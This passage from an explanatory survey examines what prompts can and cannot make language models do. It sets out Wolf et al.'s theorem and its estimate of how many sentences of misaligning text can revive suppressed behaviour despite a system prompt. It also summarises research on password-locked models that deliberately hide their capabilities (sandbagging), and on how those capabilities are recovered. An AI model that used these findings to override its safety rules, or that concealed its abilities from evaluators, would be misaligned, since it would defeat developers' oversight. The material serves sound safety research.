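$$\|a_\perp\|>k\,\frac{e^{s}\,v}{g},$$

where $s$ is an upper limit on a prompt token's score, $v$ is an upper limit on the length of its value vector, and $g$ is the sum of the input tokens' exponentiated scores. With $g=10$, $s=1$ and $v=1$, each prompt token can cancel at most 0.27, so a perpendicular part of length 0.8 requires at least three tokens. If scores can go as high as 20, the limit for one token is about 48 million, and the bound excludes practically nothing. It also loosens as the prompt gets longer. The two-example theorem holds for prompts of any length because one prompt has to serve two inputs.

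In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts of one to five vectors on models from four families, with up to 3 billion parameters. They counted a success only if the model generated the entire target text by itself without an error. For each prompt length, the success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then collapsed. The text length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors.

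A count of the prompts that a finite-precision model can distinguish predicts this pattern. The predicted limit was 8 to 20 times the measured one across the seven models compared, and a closer analysis of the models' vectors reduced this to 5 to 11 times.

Meyer and colleagues also fine-tuned models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, and accuracy dropped abruptly on longer strings. They interpret this as a limit that holds for prompts of any length. But the limit given by their formula grows exponentially with the dimension of the vectors, so it is far above the length of any string they tested. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned to copy only short strings.

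Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that, with exact real numbers, most modern transformer designs can produce any output vectors if someone can choose all the input vectors. Each block adds to its input $x$ a term computed from a normalised copy of $x$. Normalisation keeps the copy bounded, so the added term is bounded too. Suppose $x$ is a single number and the term always lies between −2 and 2. The output is then at most 5 when $x=3$ and at least 5 when $x=7$, so by continuity it equals 5 for some $x$ from 3 to 7. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many dimensions.

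As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors for which GPT-2's last layer decodes to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model's training. The theorem doesn't cover a prompt placed in front of a user's question, because the question's vectors are fixed. It also doesn't directly cover prompts made of ordinary tokens, or text that a model generates one token at a time.

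Controlling the most probable token is also easier than controlling all the probabilities. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, tuned soft prompts to make four models reproduce chosen next-token distributions. Distributions concentrated on very few tokens and nearly uniform ones were easy to reproduce, but random distributions between these extremes remained hard. Models with random weights showed the same pattern, so pretraining is not the cause, but the output layer may be part of it. In Llama-3.2-1B, 2,048 numbers determine the probabilities of 128,256 tokens, so no prompt can set all these probabilities independently.

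### One prompt for many inputs

A prompt that works for one input may fail on another. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) optimised a separate piece of text for each of 30 questions, which made four small models answer in German in 87% to 100% of cases. This doesn't show that any single text would have worked for all 30 questions. Each text also came after its question, so its tokens could attend to the question. In a causal model, the tokens of a prompt placed before the question cannot do this.

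Cheng and colleagues asked small chat models for stories with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. With a plain request, none of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters covered the full range, even after several rounds of feedback. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it from at least 90% of starting texts, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't. Larger Qwen models did better, but even the one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing a level at random.

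Their method's statistical guarantee applies only to requests like the ones they sampled. If formality has ten levels, 104 requests are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every level that turns up at least 5% of the time. An unusual prompt might still reach a level that ordinary requests almost never produce.

### Bringing back a behaviour that training made rare

If training makes an unwanted behaviour rare without removing it, can a prompt bring it back? Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that it can. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

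$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+,$$

where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $P_-$ before any prompt. Text typical of $P_-$ raises its weight, just as a run of tails made the always-tails coin more probable in the Bayesian account of prompting.

The theorem has two main conditions. Each sentence drawn from $P_-$ must raise the log odds in favour of $P_-$ by more than some fixed $\beta$ on average, however long the text already is. $P_-$ must also go on behaving badly whatever text comes before. A prompt of

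$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\epsilon+\ln4\right)$$

sentences then makes the whole model behave almost as badly as $P_-$, to within $\epsilon$ on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is two in a billion and $\beta=5$. Each sentence multiplies the odds by about 150, so four sentences make the two components about equally likely, and six are enough for $\epsilon=0.01$. A behaviour a hundred times rarer would need only one more.

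The theorem depends mainly on the mixture assumption. A model that ignores its prompt and misbehaves at random in one sentence out of a hundred has a positive probability of misbehaving, but no prompt can increase it. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because the model has no component that always misbehaves. Such a component would give a run of $n$ bad sentences a probability of at least $\alpha$ for every $n$, while this model gives it $0.01^n$. A real model may also return to good behaviour after a bad passage, which a permanently bad component cannot represent.

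Wolf and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that a model trained on text from many sources can be written as a mixture of those sources. This makes some mixture plausible, but it doesn't show that part of it stays bad in every context. Positive probability alone can't be the criterion either, because a softmax model gives every possible text some probability.

The researchers tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract $P_-$ from a real model, so they used LoRA to train a copy that expressed an unwanted attitude, and gave the original model text written by the copy. After about three sentences, the original's answers had shifted towards the copy's. The researchers tested only disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the results don't show that a few sentences can bring out a dangerous skill.

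The theorem doesn't provide a prompt that determines the model's response to every later input, because later text typical of $P_+$, including the model's own well-behaved replies, lowers the odds again. If a developer has the model write $n$ answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the bound grows by only $(\ln n)/\beta$ sentences, or about 1.4 for a thousand answers when $\beta=5$.

### Testing a model with prompts alone

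Effective prompts can be hard for a person to think of. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that machine-optimised prompts look meaningless and consist mostly of punctuation and rare nouns. But Jiang and Haghtalab note that a proof that finding a prompt is hard in the worst case doesn't protect a model, because an attacker needs to succeed only in some cases.

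A tester who fails to bring out an ability with prompts therefore can't conclude that the model lacks it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Simple prompting often fails to reveal everything a model can do, but fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the locked abilities in full. It could also unlock other abilities, even ones behind different passwords. This suggests that fine-tuning removed a lock rather than teaching the abilities from scratch.

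The password is always a working prompt for these models. But a tester is very unlikely to guess a password of eight random lower-case letters, because there are about 209 billion possibilities. A test that uses only prompts would therefore be just as inconclusive even if a prompt could make the model do anything, so the one-layer theorems are not the reason to distrust it.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in a 2025 benchmark, The Elicitation Game. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), they found that both methods could bring out hidden abilities, and they recommended fine-tuning. The same paper adds a third method, which edits the model's internal activations. This method matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models but recovered nothing from models that hide abilities through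 circuit-breaking, a technique that reroutes activations on every pass. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely used way to recover abilities that a model conceals.

Fine-tuning can miss abilities too. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for instance when the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them. Fine-tuning can also teach the model something new, and the resulting score would then overstate what users can get from the frozen model. This overstatement matters less when the weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune the model and the score after fine-tuning is the relevant one.

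### What a system prompt can guarantee

A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation, usually to set rules. It has to work for all inputs, including ones written to defeat it. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that misaligning text can still overcome a system prompt, and that the length sufficient to do so grows roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. With their estimates for Llama 2 13B chat, a system prompt of ten sentences adds about 20 sentences to that length. They conclude that the misaligning text must get longer, but the proof only gives an upper bound on the length needed, and they acknowledge in an appendix that shorter prompts may work. In their experiment, the default system prompt delayed the shift to misaligned behaviour by about one sentence.

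Models can also stop following instructions without an adversary. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured how well models keep following a user's instructions over a long conversation. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single instruction and by more than 40% with several at once. These instructions came from users, so models might follow a system prompt for longer if they are trained to prioritise it.

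The benefit of a system prompt varies between models. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), removing a system prompt that explained the task lowered Gemini-3-pro's robustness score on multi-turn instructions from 61.5 to 52.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 46.3 to 43.3. Llama-4 did slightly better without the prompt.

The kind of rule also matters. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in long agent tasks, models become less likely to obey prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points, but keep following instructions to include something. The paper attributes the decay mainly to diluted attention, since by turn 25 a policy given at turn 2 competes with 23 turns of later text. Earlier replies may also contribute, because a model that follows an instruction to include something gives an example of it in every reply, while obeying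 a ban produces no visible example of the rule. The experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

In a single attention layer, later text can dilute the attention given to a policy's tokens, but this isn't inevitable, because training could produce heads that score those tokens much higher than the later text. The two-example theorem doesn't show that system prompts must fail either, because it concerns exact output vectors, and many different outputs can satisfy a rule such as "answer in English".

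A developer who needs a rule to hold every time has to enforce it outside the model, for example with a program that checks each answer for a banned phrase before the user sees it. Jiang and Haghtalab likewise conclude that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence, and they discuss output filters as the main alternative. Filters can make mistakes too, but a check for an exact phrase works the same way whatever the prompt contains.
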